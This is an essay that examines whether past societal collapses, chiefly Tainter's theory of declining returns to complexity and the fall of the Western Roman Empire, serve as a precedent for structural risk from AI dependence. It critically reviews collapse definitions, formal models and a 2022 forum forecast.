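# The collapse of complex societies as a precedent for structural AI failure

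## What collapse means and how it entered the argument about AI

Societal collapse is the rapid loss of much of the organisation that holds a society together, such as its central government, specialised trades and long-distance exchange. The best-known case is the Western Roman Empire, whose last emperor lost his throne in 476 AD. Archaeologists also use the term for the fall of the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, of the Maya cities of the southern lowlands in the eighth and ninth centuries AD, and of many smaller societies. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat these cases as precedents. They argue that a society that came to depend on AI could break down in a similar way even if no AI system turned against people and nobody intended harm.

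### What counts as a collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", and most later writers start from this definition. Complexity means the number of distinct parts, specialised roles and levels of control in a society, and the means of holding them together. "Established" means lasting more than one or two generations, so he doesn't count the short-lived Carolingian Empire as a case of collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and he classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline. The usual signs of collapse are a flatter social order, fewer specialists, weaker central control, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government.

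By this definition, a government can fall without a collapse. In China, the Chou dynasty displaced the Shang by 1122 BC and ruled through a feudal system that later generations remembered as a golden age. In 771 BC, the last Western Chou king died in battle and northerners sacked his capital. The royal house moved to a new capital in the east, but it had lost its power, and rival states fought until 221 BC. Tainter counts the events of 771 BC as a collapse, although the dynasty survived them and the centuries of disorder produced Confucius.

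Conquest is also different from collapse. After Cyrus the Great took Babylon, Mesopotamia passed from one foreign empire to the next for a thousand years, while its farming, population and cities mostly grew. Its great collapse came between the seventh and tenth centuries AD, when tax revenue from some formerly prosperous districts fell by 90% or more within a single lifetime.

Population loss often accompanies collapse but is not part of the definition. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, communities with chiefs and ranks periodically become egalitarian again when their members grow disaffected. Tainter counts each of these changes as a collapse, whether or not many people die. Human extinction is even further from the definition, because collapse is a change in how the survivors live together.

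Steel, Belotti and colleagues point out in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* that scholars have not agreed on this definition. One objection is that it does not make clear why collapse is bad. The colonial empires of the mid-twentieth century lost a great deal of hierarchy, and most people welcome their end. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo therefore propose that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, in a way that is hard to reverse. Whether Maya society collapsed can depend on which definition is used. Both sides of the debate about the Maya agree that the class of divine kings largely disappeared. If the people who left the cities died of hunger, disease and war, the society collapsed under either definition, but if they moved away to better opportunities, Steel,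 Giang and Mintz-Woo would call it adaptation.

A state that handed most of its clerical work to machines might lose whole professions and layers of administration while everyone stayed fed and housed. That could look like a large loss of complexity if only human roles were counted, but few people would call it a catastrophe. The danger that concerns writers on AI is closer to one Tainter describes in a second passage, where the structure that provides services to a population loses its capability or vanishes. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Collapse* sets this passage beside his definition.

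Critics also dispute the timescale. *How Civilizations Fall: A Theory of Catabolic Collapse* gives a rival account in which many of Tainter's own examples took centuries. Tainter's summaries offer some support for this. He dates the Chou kings' loss of power from 934 BC, more than 160 years before the capital fell. A "few decades" describes the last phase of such cases better than the whole decline. A slow decline would also leave people more time to notice and respond, so the choice of starting date affects how alarming the precedent is.

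### Risk without a culprit

By 2019, people commonly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political ends. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both labels tend to capture only the last step in a longer chain of causes, and they added a structural perspective. Structural AI risk arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and dependencies, rather than from a single malicious user or rogue system.

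They identify it by asking whether the danger would have stayed about the same if the malicious person had lacked access or the engineer had been more careful. If so, its source lies in the situation that people were acting in. With an avalanche, they suggest, it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is Europe's railways in 1914. The trains ran as intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and either completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

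AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better sensors and data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state may fear losing its means of retaliation and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI weapon takes part in the fighting. The situation can also change how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

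That crash would ordinarily be called an accident too, and this overlap is a weakness in the scheme. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a category reserved for harms with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Most large harms involve a mix of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so the structural perspective is more useful for examining the causes of any harm than for putting some harms in a separate category.

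Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples are war, monopoly, lost jobs and eroded privacy, not fallen civilisations. But they called for historians and social scientists to join the work on AI policy, because many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone necessarily wanting them. The collapse of societies is an obvious subject for these scholars to examine.

### Why the response can matter more than the shock

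A vocabulary for connecting the two subjects came from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared as a paper in 2018, complained that research on threats to humanity had concentrated on spectacular single causes, such as a nuclear war or a superintelligent machine. They split risk into three factors:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

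A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society's political, economic or legal systems that makes it more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is how much the two come into contact. For a city in an earthquake zone, the hazard is an earthquake, the vulnerability is in buildings and institutions that cannot withstand it, and the exposure comes from the city's location.

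Nobody has units for the vulnerability of a civilisation, so the formula can't be used for calculation. But because it multiplies its terms, a small hazard may be enough where vulnerability and exposure are high, as Liu and colleagues themselves conclude. They suggest that AI could contribute through unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda, which are not catastrophic alone but could together ruin the cooperation that countries need to deal with other dangers.

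Their use of history is less secure. They call past collapses "boring", meaning slow and tangled, but then quote the historian Niall Ferguson's view that a civilisation can seem stable until a slight disturbance tips it into crisis. Both descriptions could be true of a society that weakened slowly and then ended quickly, but that needs to be shown case by case.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, explain how a small disturbance could have a large effect. In a process they call amplification, a hazard sets off responses inside the system that do far more damage than the hazard did directly. They picture a society as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, because stabilising feedbacks counteract the change. A push that is large enough carries it over the rim and down the other side, where each change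 causes further change in the same direction. If the valley is shallower, a smaller push is enough.

In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal, costing billions of dollars in lost trade income. People's attempts to protect themselves can also amplify a shock. When world food prices jump, governments restrict exports, which usually pushes prices higher.

Close connections make small failures less likely and large ones worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tie them together and each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The article names two more sources of growing vulnerability. One is a loss of diversity, as in a food supply that rests on a few staple grains. The other is reliance on technologies that no individual fully understands, where people may have lost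 the older methods they would need if the technology failed. (Exposure drops out as a separate factor in this account, because at global scale it is hard to pull apart from vulnerability: the air routes that weaken the world's defences against an epidemic are also what exposes distant countries to it.)

Arnscheidt and colleagues draw a key point of consensus from research on past societies and ecosystems: a particular hazard may start a collapse, but feedbacks within the system determine how it plays out. This framework sorts causes, and its creators warn that it is not a complete causal model. Nobody has measured how resilient the present system is.

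### The argument from precedent

With these terms in hand, the argument that past collapses are a warning about AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex societies have collapsed without any single agent intending it.
2. Interdependence among their parts, and the decay of their institutions, drove those collapses.
3. Dependence on AI increases both interdependence and institutional decay.
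4. So dependence on AI could bring about a similar collapse, without any single agent intending it.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical, and the evidence for them comes from excavations and old texts. Premise 3 is about AI, and only evidence about present systems and the organisations that use them can support it. The conclusion also assumes, without stating it, that modern societies resemble ancient ones in the respects that matter. Tainter thinks the two differ in how susceptible they are to collapse.

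Premise 1 is the safest. An invader could want Roman land without wanting to end Roman administration. Premise 2 is much more open to dispute. Tainter sorts earlier explanations of collapse into eleven groups, including resource depletion, natural catastrophe, intruders, mismanagement and chance. His own explanation is that added complexity brings a society less and less benefit. If drought or invasion was the main cause of a given collapse, that case lends little support to a worry about AI. A list of collapses also omits the interdependent societies that survived their crises, so it cannot show how often interdependence leads to collapse.

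Premise 3 could be false, because AI might make institutions more capable or give them better warning of trouble. The conclusion is only that a collapse could happen, and it could still be very unlikely. The argument can also be made without a Roman precedent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which local disruptions from AI add up until a modest disturbance sets off cascading failures.

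### A forecast of collapse from 2022

A six-part series published in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, was an early and unusually explicit use of the historical argument. It treated the collapse of nations, like earlier collapses, as a danger distinct from human extinction and likely to arrive sooner. Its central variable was social cohesion, roughly how much people act as though the welfare of others in their group were their own concern.

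*AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6* attributes a fall in social cohesion to what social media companies chose to maximise. They tune their feeds to keep users on the site, and the feeds promote divisive issues because those hold attention. The author, who had worked for both social media and search companies, contrasts this with search companies, which count it as a success when a user clicks a link quickly and does not come back.

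Governments could add to the damage by using bots to shout down critics, who would then resent their fellow citizens for attacks made by bots. The decline also reinforces itself, because developers who feel little solidarity with their users cannot agree on what would be good for those users and settle for whatever is easy to measure. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* proposes remedies based on this diagnosis, including a possible right not to be "nudged" too hard.

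This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since the harm could arise even if each company ran its feed exactly as intended. The mechanism is clear, but the evidence for it is weaker. The series cites a correlation between heavy passive use of social media and poor mental health. That falls well short of showing that feeds have lowered the cohesion of a whole country, or that low cohesion makes countries collapse.

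The author nevertheless put the chance that Western civilisation would collapse by 2033 at 31% if nobody aligned narrow AI (systems for limited tasks such as ranking posts) with human interests. Without that alignment, the chance of collapse by 2070 was put at 92%, even if nobody built general AI. If the two figures are treated as one continuous forecast from 2022, the risk is about 3% a year up to 2033 and nearly 6% a year after that.

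Both numbers rest on the author's judgement of current trends and a reading of history that relies heavily on cyclical theories of empire, not on a calculation. The series credits the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun with the idea that empires last about 250 years, give or take 20, as their cohesion weakens, and it notes that the United States would reach that age in 2026. (Ibn Khaldun's own figure for a dynasty was three generations of about forty years.) It then plays down the exact number and turns to a later scheme in which empires pass through seven ages, from explorers to decline, with the United States now in the age of celebrity and decadence. It names the end of the Civil War, the Great Depression and the years 1971 to 1973 as American turning points, but gives no rule that would have picked out those dates in advance. Without such a rule, a theory of stages can fit almost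 any country's past.

The forecasts also cover a different event from the one archaeologists study. The series predicts that collapse will take the form of hyperinflation, civil war or a fall in life expectancy below 65, with hyperinflation the most likely. Its examples of hyperinflation include Germany in 1923 and Hungary in 1946, but both states survived and replaced their currencies. It also cites the pound's loss of 90% of its value between 1950 and 1982, after the end of the British Empire. Tainter separates the end of that empire from most of his cases because the administration at home survived. If the American currency were ruined but the country's courts, farms and power stations still worked, the forecast would come true without a collapse in Tainter's sense.

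## Tainter's theory of declining returns to complexity

The argument from precedent requires evidence that interdependence and institutional decay caused past collapses. Tainter's theory supports part of that premise by explaining how institutions that once worked well could fail a society without sabotage or gross incompetence. He attributes such failures to the resources needed to sustain complexity.

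### How solutions use up reserves

Tainter, in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, sums up the theory in four propositions:

1. Human societies are problem-solving organisations.
2. Social and political systems need energy to keep them going.
3. Greater complexity costs more per head.
4. Spending on complexity as a way of solving problems often reaches a point where marginal returns decline.

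When harvests fail or a neighbour attacks, a government may dig canals, appoint officials to store grain or raise a larger army. Each response adds specialists and rules to coordinate them. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification, Tainter used the American landings in North Africa in 1942 to distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. The army shipped about 500,000 kinds of item, but crews had loaded them haphazardly, so the troops had to unload almost everything to find anything. He calls the operation complicated rather than complex because it had many parts but too little organisation to make them work together.

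Both the parts of a society and their organisation take work to maintain. Before fossil fuels, this was mostly human labour, so people in more complex societies worked harder. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, argues that people dislike working harder and often avoid it. The !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, got all the food they needed from two and a half days' work a week, and preferred leisure to a surplus. People accept more complexity because it usually solves an immediate problem.

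Returns decline because people try the cheap and easy solutions first. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and improved sanitation. Yield per cow rose by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. The Soviet economist S. G. Strumilin estimated in 1924 that the first two years of schooling each raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5%. The third year added 8%, and the next three added 4 to 5% each.

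Another of Tainter's examples is weaker because it measures the average return, while his theory is about the marginal return. He divides American life expectancy by health spending as a share of national product, and finds that the result fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. But people would live for some decades with no health service, so this ratio would fall as spending rose even if every extra dollar bought the same amount of extra life.

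Declining returns weaken a society in two ways, first by depleting its reserves. Governments can plan for small, recurring troubles such as a local crop failure, but a major drought or invasion requires reserves such as spare farmland, stored grain or a full treasury. A society with declining returns gradually uses these up on its ordinary running costs. It then has to meet the next emergency out of the current year's income, and even if it succeeds, it has less left for the one after.

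Declining returns also weaken people's support for their society. Taxes rise while roads, canals and frontier defences get worse, and people in some regions begin to see an advantage in independence. Peasants may stop caring who rules them. The government then has to spend more on persuasion and control while its tax base shrinks.

Tainter thinks collapse is a matter of probability from this point on. If a society faces a 1% chance each year of a shock it lacks the resources to survive, the chance of meeting one within a century is about 63%. Any society with a constant risk will eventually meet such a shock, so the theory's substantive claim is that declining returns bring collapse sooner by making smaller shocks fatal.

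Tainter's theory explains why a society can collapse after a disaster similar to ones it has survived. Explanations based on a single disaster leave this question open. Roman (2023) points out in *Theories and Models* that the Minoans had lived through earthquakes before, and that blaming a collapse on the last of many similar disasters is cherry-picking. A full explanation has to account for what had changed inside the society since the earlier disasters.

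In Tainter's account, a society can collapse even if none of its officials are corrupt or foolish. Each step toward greater complexity is small, manageable and reasonable when somebody takes it, but the accumulated burden causes damage. This makes the theory a good historical counterpart to structural risk.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a society spends C units a year on complexity and receives benefits worth 20√C units. Its net benefit, 20√C − C, is all it has available for an emergency. One more unit of spending adds about 10/√C units of benefit.

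| Spending (C) | Total benefit | Net benefit | Benefit from one more unit | Left after a shock costing 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | about 2 | −5 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | about 1 | 20 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | about 0.67 | −5 |

As spending rises from 25 to 100, the marginal return halves, but net benefit keeps growing. It peaks at 100, where one more unit returns only what it costs. After that, each extra unit costs more than it returns. At 225 the society spends nine times as much as it did at 25 for no more net benefit, and it can no longer absorb a shock of 80, which it would have survived at the peak.

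The small society would also lack the resources to handle that shock, but it can improve its position by growing. The overextended society would make itself poorer by responding to trouble in its usual way.

The example also shows that Tainter's argument is imprecise about when the danger starts. He dates a society's growing vulnerability from the point where marginal returns start to decline, but here they decline from the beginning and the society does well for a long time. The danger starts later, when an extra unit returns less than the resources put into it, so evidence of declining returns in farming or schooling does not by itself show that a society is in trouble.

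In Tainter's own curve, the marginal returns to complexity rise at first and then decline. Eventually the total benefit also falls, because taxes damage the farming and trade that fund everything else. His version is harsher than the invented example, in which the total keeps rising.

### Why societies go past the best point

Tainter's explanation for why a government would go past 100, the sensible stopping point on the invented figures, is that new problems keep arriving. Foragers can scatter when food runs short, but a dense farming population often has nowhere to go and must organise to deal with the shortage. Much of the new spending only restores what the society already had, as when a larger army holds the same frontier.

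In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader complains that this answer is underdeveloped and pieces together a better one from passages scattered through Tainter's 1988 book. Farmers can give up their least productive methods and a government can close a laboratory, but political organisations are much harder to shrink. Taxpayers look for loopholes and officials close them, so both sides need more specialists. If a government gives out free bread to keep a city quiet, people soon treat it as the minimum they will accept.

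A state can put off declining returns by finding a new source of energy. For most of history this meant conquest, which brought in the stored wealth of the defeated and part of their yearly harvest. Industrial societies have used fossil fuels and nuclear power, and a new technology can have a similar effect. Returns then rise for a while before declining again. Conquest also leaves the state with a longer border and more people to govern, so a later collapse affects a wider area.

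Deliberate simplification is much rarer. Tainter's example is the Byzantine Empire, which lost its richest provinces to Arab armies in the seventh century. The emperors halved military pay in 616 and again around 659. They then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service, which turned an expensive army into one that fed itself. They also merged the civil administration of the provinces into the military. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. But the empire recovered, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size.

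Tainter said on The Great Simplification podcast that he had found no other society that survived by simplifying, and that the Byzantines did it only because they had no choice. Their case shows that a large state can reduce its complexity and survive, though this requires sacrifices that few governments would make voluntarily.

### Collapse as a way of economising

If some of a society's complexity uses more resources than it returns, losing that part may be a sensible adjustment. Tainter calls collapse "an economizing process" because it restores a better return on the resources people put into organisation. In the invented example, a society whose complexity fell from 225 to 25 would lose two-thirds of its total benefits but have the same net benefit as before. On this view, collapse is not a failure to adapt to circumstances.

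The Chacoan society of the San Juan Basin in the American Southwest, one of Tainter's three main cases alongside Rome and the Maya, arose around 900 AD and dispersed by about 1200. Crops at high and low elevations became available at different times of year, so communities gained by trading food, and a shared administration saved each of them from finding its own partners. The system brought good returns at first. As more communities joined, it became less diverse and less effective, while a major building programme raised its cost. The Chacoans did not expand the system again when the last drought came, and Tainter infers that the benefit would not have justified the cost.

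The Chacoans left no writing, so nobody knows how they saw the choice. Tainter admits that the attitudes of the Chacoan and Maya populations to their administrators "cannot be known", but adds that they are easy to imagine. The material evidence can show that costs rose and that people abandoned the system, but not that they abandoned it because they had weighed those costs.

The claim also applies mainly to people who can feed themselves. Farmers may gain when taxation ends, but scribes and soldiers probably do not. The heavy loss of population in the Maya lowlands is hard to square with the claim, though Tainter answers that it may not have coincided with the collapse. He adds that a choice that saves effort in the short term can still turn out badly. In industrial societies, where few people produce food, he expects a collapse to cause enormous loss of life. "Economising" therefore describes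 why people might let a system collapse, and has little bearing on how well they would live afterwards.

### The role of neighbours

Declining returns do not always end in collapse. Under Tainter's definition, collapse can happen only in a power vacuum. If a strong neighbour is close enough to take over a failing state, the state changes rulers instead. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires lost territory to growing rivals in this way for centuries.

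The condition matters most among neighbouring states of roughly equal strength, which the archaeologist Colin Renfrew called peer polities. If one of them cuts its army and administration to save money, a neighbour may absorb it. Each state therefore has to match its rivals' spending, even when the return is poor.

Early modern Europe shows how expensive complexity can become. Tainter recounts that several states enlarged their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and that the cost of putting a soldier in the field rose by 500% in the decades before 1630. Siena built costly new fortifications against Florence, then had no money left for its army and lost its independence anyway. Europe's states kept going because they could draw on colonies and later fossil fuels, which Tainter attributes partly to luck.

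Without such a subsidy, all the competitors may become exhausted at about the same time. Tainter uses this to explain why the Maya cities fell within a few decades of each other and the Mycenaean palace states of Greece fell together. In both regions, no outside power was near enough and strong enough to take over. He also suggests that competition led unhappy subjects in Europe to press for a share in government rather than withdraw support from their king, which would only have brought in another much like him.

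Tainter's rule that collapse occurs only in a power vacuum is partly true by definition, because he doesn't count conquest as collapse. The substantive claim is that competition stops states from economising on their own, and the European evidence supports it well.

Tainter concluded from the same reasoning that a modern collapse would be global. States now cover nearly all the inhabited world and compete with one another, so if one failed, others could step in. A power vacuum would open only if they all ran out of resources together. In Tainter's account, this would happen because rivalry had driven them all to exhaust their resources, not because failures had spread through trade or shared technology.

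Tainter's conclusion describes the form a collapse would take, but not how likely one is. It is also too strict, because a single state can lose much of its organisation while the rest of the world carries on. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and no neighbour annexed the country. Utah State University, where Tainter taught, reports his milder view that global connections could bring total collapse but also let countries support neighbours in crisis, and that humanity "tends to muddle through".

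### Two formal models

Researchers have tried to turn the theory into equations. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, describe a society as a chain of four stocks: natural resources, the economy, "bureaucracy" and pollution. Bureaucracy includes everything they class as unproductive, such as the army, the nobility and the priests. Energy moves down the chain, and each flow depends on the size of the stocks it connects. The flow from resources into the economy, which they call production, works like this:

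Production = constant × Resources × Economy × (1 + Bureaucracy)

Bureaucracy helps production, but maintaining it also drains the economy. In the main model run, resources do not renew, and the economy and the bureaucracy grow, peak and then shrink, usually faster than they grew.

Bardi and colleagues then plot production against the size of the bureaucracy. Production first rises with bureaucracy and later falls, as on Tainter's curve. When the bureaucracy shrinks again, production does not return to its earlier level, because the resources that supported the growth have been used up. A government in this model therefore could not restore prosperity by cutting its staff.

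They take these results as support for Tainter, but their equation contains no declining return to organisation as such. With resources and the economy held fixed, every extra unit of bureaucracy adds the same amount to production. The decline comes from the drain on the economy and the depletion of resources. A simpler version with only two stocks and no separate bureaucracy gives a similar curve, as do data on American whaling from 1820 to 1880, when fleets were running out of whales. The model fits a theory of resource depletion at least as well as it fits Tainter's, and Tainter thinks depletion alone cannot explain collapse.

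Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, leave depletion out. Their society has 400 members with random links between them, and all of them start as labourers. An administrator produces nothing but makes every labourer linked to them more productive. At each step, chance decides how good the harvest is:

E = R(L + C^φ)

E is the energy produced, R is the quality of the harvest (at most 1), L is the number of labourers without an administrator, and C is the number with one. In the main example the exponent φ is 1.05, so coordinated labourers produce somewhat more than the same number would without an administrator. Whenever energy per head falls below 1, the society appoints one more administrator from its best-connected coordinated labourers.

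The first administrators have many links and raise output a great deal. Later ones add less, and eventually each appointment removes more labour than it makes up for. Even in a perfect year, with every remaining labourer coordinated, the society needs about 301 labourers to produce 400 units, so once it has more than about 99 administrators, it can never meet its needs again. It still responds by appointing another, until everyone is an administrator and nobody produces anything.

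Schunck and colleagues found that a society can delay or avoid this outcome by making coordinated labour more productive, or by letting people switch roles at random so that some administrators go back to productive work. If at least one person switches per step on average, the society usually lasts for a very long time, but its members may not live well. In one run with frequent switching, just over half the members were administrators and output was about half of what the society needed.

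In the basic model, the administration can shrink only through random switching. Schunck and colleagues chose this because Tainter argues that societies rarely simplify by choice, but they therefore assume the step that most needs proof. They contrast their result with an earlier model by Guzmán and colleagues, in which the number of warriors depended on the food available, so the warrior class could not outgrow its food supply. In that model, collapse became less common as societies grew more complex.

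Both models show that Tainter's reasoning can be made consistent. Quite different assumptions can produce the same curve, so a model that reproduces it does not show that history followed it. Bardi and colleagues say their models do not describe specific cases, and Schunck and colleagues call their approach highly conceptual.

### Objections to the theory

Complexity has no standard unit of measurement. A historian can count officials or soldiers, but it isn't clear how to add them to irrigation rules and temple ranks, or how to compare the total with benefits such as public order. Tainter accepts that no collapsed ancient society kept the records needed for a quantitative test, and that such data are hard to get even for modern societies. He relies instead on detailed case studies, which can show whether complexity took more resources while conditions stagnated, but not where a society was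 on the curve of returns to complexity, and therefore not how close it was to collapse.

A theory this flexible may also be able to explain any collapse after the fact. In *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’*, Paul Arbair (2026) recalls that early critics found the theory too simple, too universal and too close to making collapse inevitable, and he cites the anthropologist Edmund Leach's review in the *London Review of Books*. The charge of inevitability is only partly fair. Tainter says declining returns lead to collapse only if they continue unchecked and no neighbour steps in, and he leaves open whether every complex society must experience them.

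The charge of universality is harder to answer. Tainter argues that his principle can absorb most rival explanations. If a drought destroyed a society, declining returns had probably left it too weak to recover. If its rulers look incompetent, that may be because almost any policy looks bad when returns are falling. Reasoning like this can make every collapse look like confirmation of the theory. He suggests looking for declining returns among the Hohokam of the American Southwest because 36 burials show signs of malnutrition, though he concedes that this is "a sparse fact indeed".

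Tainter's best reply is a list of patterns that researchers could look for, such as constant benefits with rising costs, or falling benefits with constant costs. A society that collapsed while its returns were still improving would count against him. This is a real test only if the evidence of declining returns comes from before the collapse and is not inferred from the collapse itself. Bardi and colleagues see the theory's generality as a strength, because a good explanation should cover more than one case. Middleton, in *Understanding Collapse*, prefers not to offer a single explanatory model. A reasonable position between them is that declining returns are one mechanism among several, and that each case needs its own evidence.

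Tainter has observed that explanations of collapse go in and out of fashion with the issues of the day. The same caution applies to his own book, which was published in 1988 and dwells on the rising cost of energy.

The theory also accounts too little for power and inequality. It treats a society much like a single investor, although the people who decide to expand the state may not be the ones who pay for it. Suppose the rulers in the invented example take a tenth of the total benefit and bear none of the cost. Their income rises from 10 to 20 to 30 as spending rises from 25 to 100 to 225. They would gain by expanding well past the point that is best for everyone else, which explains the overshoot more directly than an endless supply of new problems.

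Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* gives inequality a central place in explaining collapse. *The People's History of Collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the book as arguing that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. Kemp also challenges histories that describe collapse from the elite's point of view. Tainter agrees with this criticism, complaining that archaeologists have dug up too many palaces and too few farms.

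Tainter replies that costs and benefits matter whether a state serves its people or exploits them. Maya peasants put up with heavy demands for centuries, so a high burden alone does not explain revolt. He thinks people resist when they get noticeably less in return for what they give, though he allows that repressive regimes may hold out somewhat longer than benign ones. This explains well why subjects withdraw their support, but not why rulers kept adding to a system whose benefits no longer covered its costs. The distribution of gains probably matters as much to the rulers' choices as the total.

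## Rising costs and failing institutions in the Western Roman Empire

The Western Roman Empire is the best documented of Tainter's three main cases, and its emperors faced rising costs with few reserves. But the eastern half of the empire had much the same institutions and outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. An explanation of the western collapse therefore has to account for why the eastern half survived.

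### From the third-century crisis to 476

The empire first came close to breaking up between 235 and 284. Tainter counts 26 legitimate emperors in those years and perhaps 50 usurpers. A new dynasty, the Sassanians, had turned Persia into a rival superpower, and its armies defeated three emperors and captured one of them, Valerian. Gaul, Britain and Spain had their own rulers from 260 to 274. Aurelian won back the breakaway provinces, and Diocletian, who reigned from 284 to 305, rebuilt the government and divided it among four rulers.

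The fourth century was calmer, but in late summer 376 two groups of Goths reached the Danube and asked the emperor Valens for asylum, as the historian Peter Heather recounts in *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*. The Huns, nomads from the steppe, had disrupted the Goths' lands north of the Black Sea. After the emperor Theodosius died in 395, his two sons ruled east and west separately, and nobody reunited the halves. A second wave of migrants entered the West between 405 and 408, and the Goths sacked Rome in 410.

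The Vandals crossed from Spain to North Africa in 429 and took Carthage in 439. In 468 the eastern and western governments sent a joint fleet to retake North Africa, but the Vandals burned many of the ships and the expedition failed. By 476 most of the provinces had been outside Roman control for years, and the western court could no longer pay its troops in Italy. The troops demanded land instead, and when the court refused, they made their commander Odoacer king and deposed the last western emperor, Romulus Augustulus.

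### How the costs of empire grew

Conquest had once paid for itself. In 167 BC, the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia, which let them stop taxing themselves. According to Tainter, the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state's budget, and Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that its value fell 36%.

Rome could plunder a conquered territory's treasury only once, but it had to pay the garrison every year. Spain and Macedonia eventually cost Rome more than they brought in, and Britain and Dacia (in modern Romania) probably never repaid the expense of conquering them. Augustus, the first emperor, largely stopped the expansion, and most of his successors ran short of money at some point. They depended on farm taxes, which were set at nearly fixed rates, and rarely borrowed. When wars with Germanic tribes used up Marcus Aurelius's reserves, he auctioned palace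 valuables.

Emperors could also put less silver in the denarius, the coin used to pay the troops. The table shows the silver content that Tainter reports and a legionary's yearly pay. The last column multiplies the two to show roughly how many pure silver coins the pay was worth.

| Emperor | Silver in the denarius | Yearly pay (denarii) | Pay in pure silver coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nero (54–68) | 92% | 225 | 207 |
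| Domitian (81–96) | 91% | 300 | 272 |
| Marcus Aurelius (161–180) | 76% | 300 | 229 |
| Septimius Severus (193–211) | 58% | 400 | 233 |

These percentages come from older measurements. Tainter's later article uses newer ones, in which Nero cut the silver from 98% to 93%. The coin's weight also changed, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that much of the rise in pay made up for the lower silver content of the coins. A soldier under Severus received less silver than one under Domitian, although his nominal pay was a third higher. The army's growth from 25 legions under Augustus to 33 under the Severan emperors was a more lasting expense.

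By the 260s, the coin that had largely replaced the denarius contained less than 5% silver. A measure of wheat that cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301, when Diocletian tried to fix prices by law. Earlier emperors had usually limited price controls to staple foods in Rome or Italy, according to ACOUP's *Collections* (2022). Diocletian's edict covered many goods across the whole empire, and it failed. The government had already begun to collect taxes in supplies or bullion, partly to avoid accepting its own coins.

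This inflation is weak evidence about the western empire's collapse in 476, because the empire recovered from it. Constantine, emperor from 306 to 337, introduced a gold coin that held its value for seven centuries, and the inflation was largely over by the fifth century. Landowners also kept much of their wealth in land and gold, so inflation in the everyday coinage did not destroy it.

The larger army and administration lasted longer. Tainter puts the army at just over 300,000 men before 235, between 500,000 and 600,000 under Diocletian and Constantine, and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. The civil service grew to more than 30,000, but he estimates that its expansion cost only as much as two or three extra legions, so most of the cost of the new system was military.

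Taxes rose to pay for it. One contemporary complained that they doubled between 324 and 364. The land tax varied little with the quality of the soil or the size of the harvest, and owners owed it even on fields that nobody farmed. A village could be liable for its neighbour's unpaid taxes. Tainter argues that farmers could not save under this system, so after a raid or a drought they had to borrow or starve. Many gave up their land and became tenants of richer men. In his view, the state was now using up the farmland and the people that supported it.

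### How lost provinces weakened the rest

In the fifth century, military defeat and falling revenue made each other worse. If a state loses a fifth of its revenue and its army still costs the same, the remaining taxpayers must pay 25% more. If it loses a third, they must pay 50% more. A government that can't collect the extra money has to shrink its army, which makes further defeats more likely.

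The loss of Africa was especially damaging. Von Rummel (2011), in *Settlement and Taxes*, describes it as a rich region with many towns, which supplied a major part of the goods that the tax system sent to Rome. Five years after Carthage fell, Valentinian III introduced a sales tax of one twenty-fourth, even though he admitted around the same time that further taxes would devastate landowners and merchants. He also had to reduce taxes in areas the invaders had ravaged. The last serious attempt to recover Africa's revenue failed in 468.

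The provinces therefore depended on each other through the treasury. Farmers in the rich Mediterranean lands paid for armies on the poorer frontiers, so losing Africa weakened the defence of places the Vandals had not attacked. This is a clear case of failure spreading from one part of a society to others. The state's inability to finance its army from the remaining revenue is enough to explain it, without declining returns to complexity.

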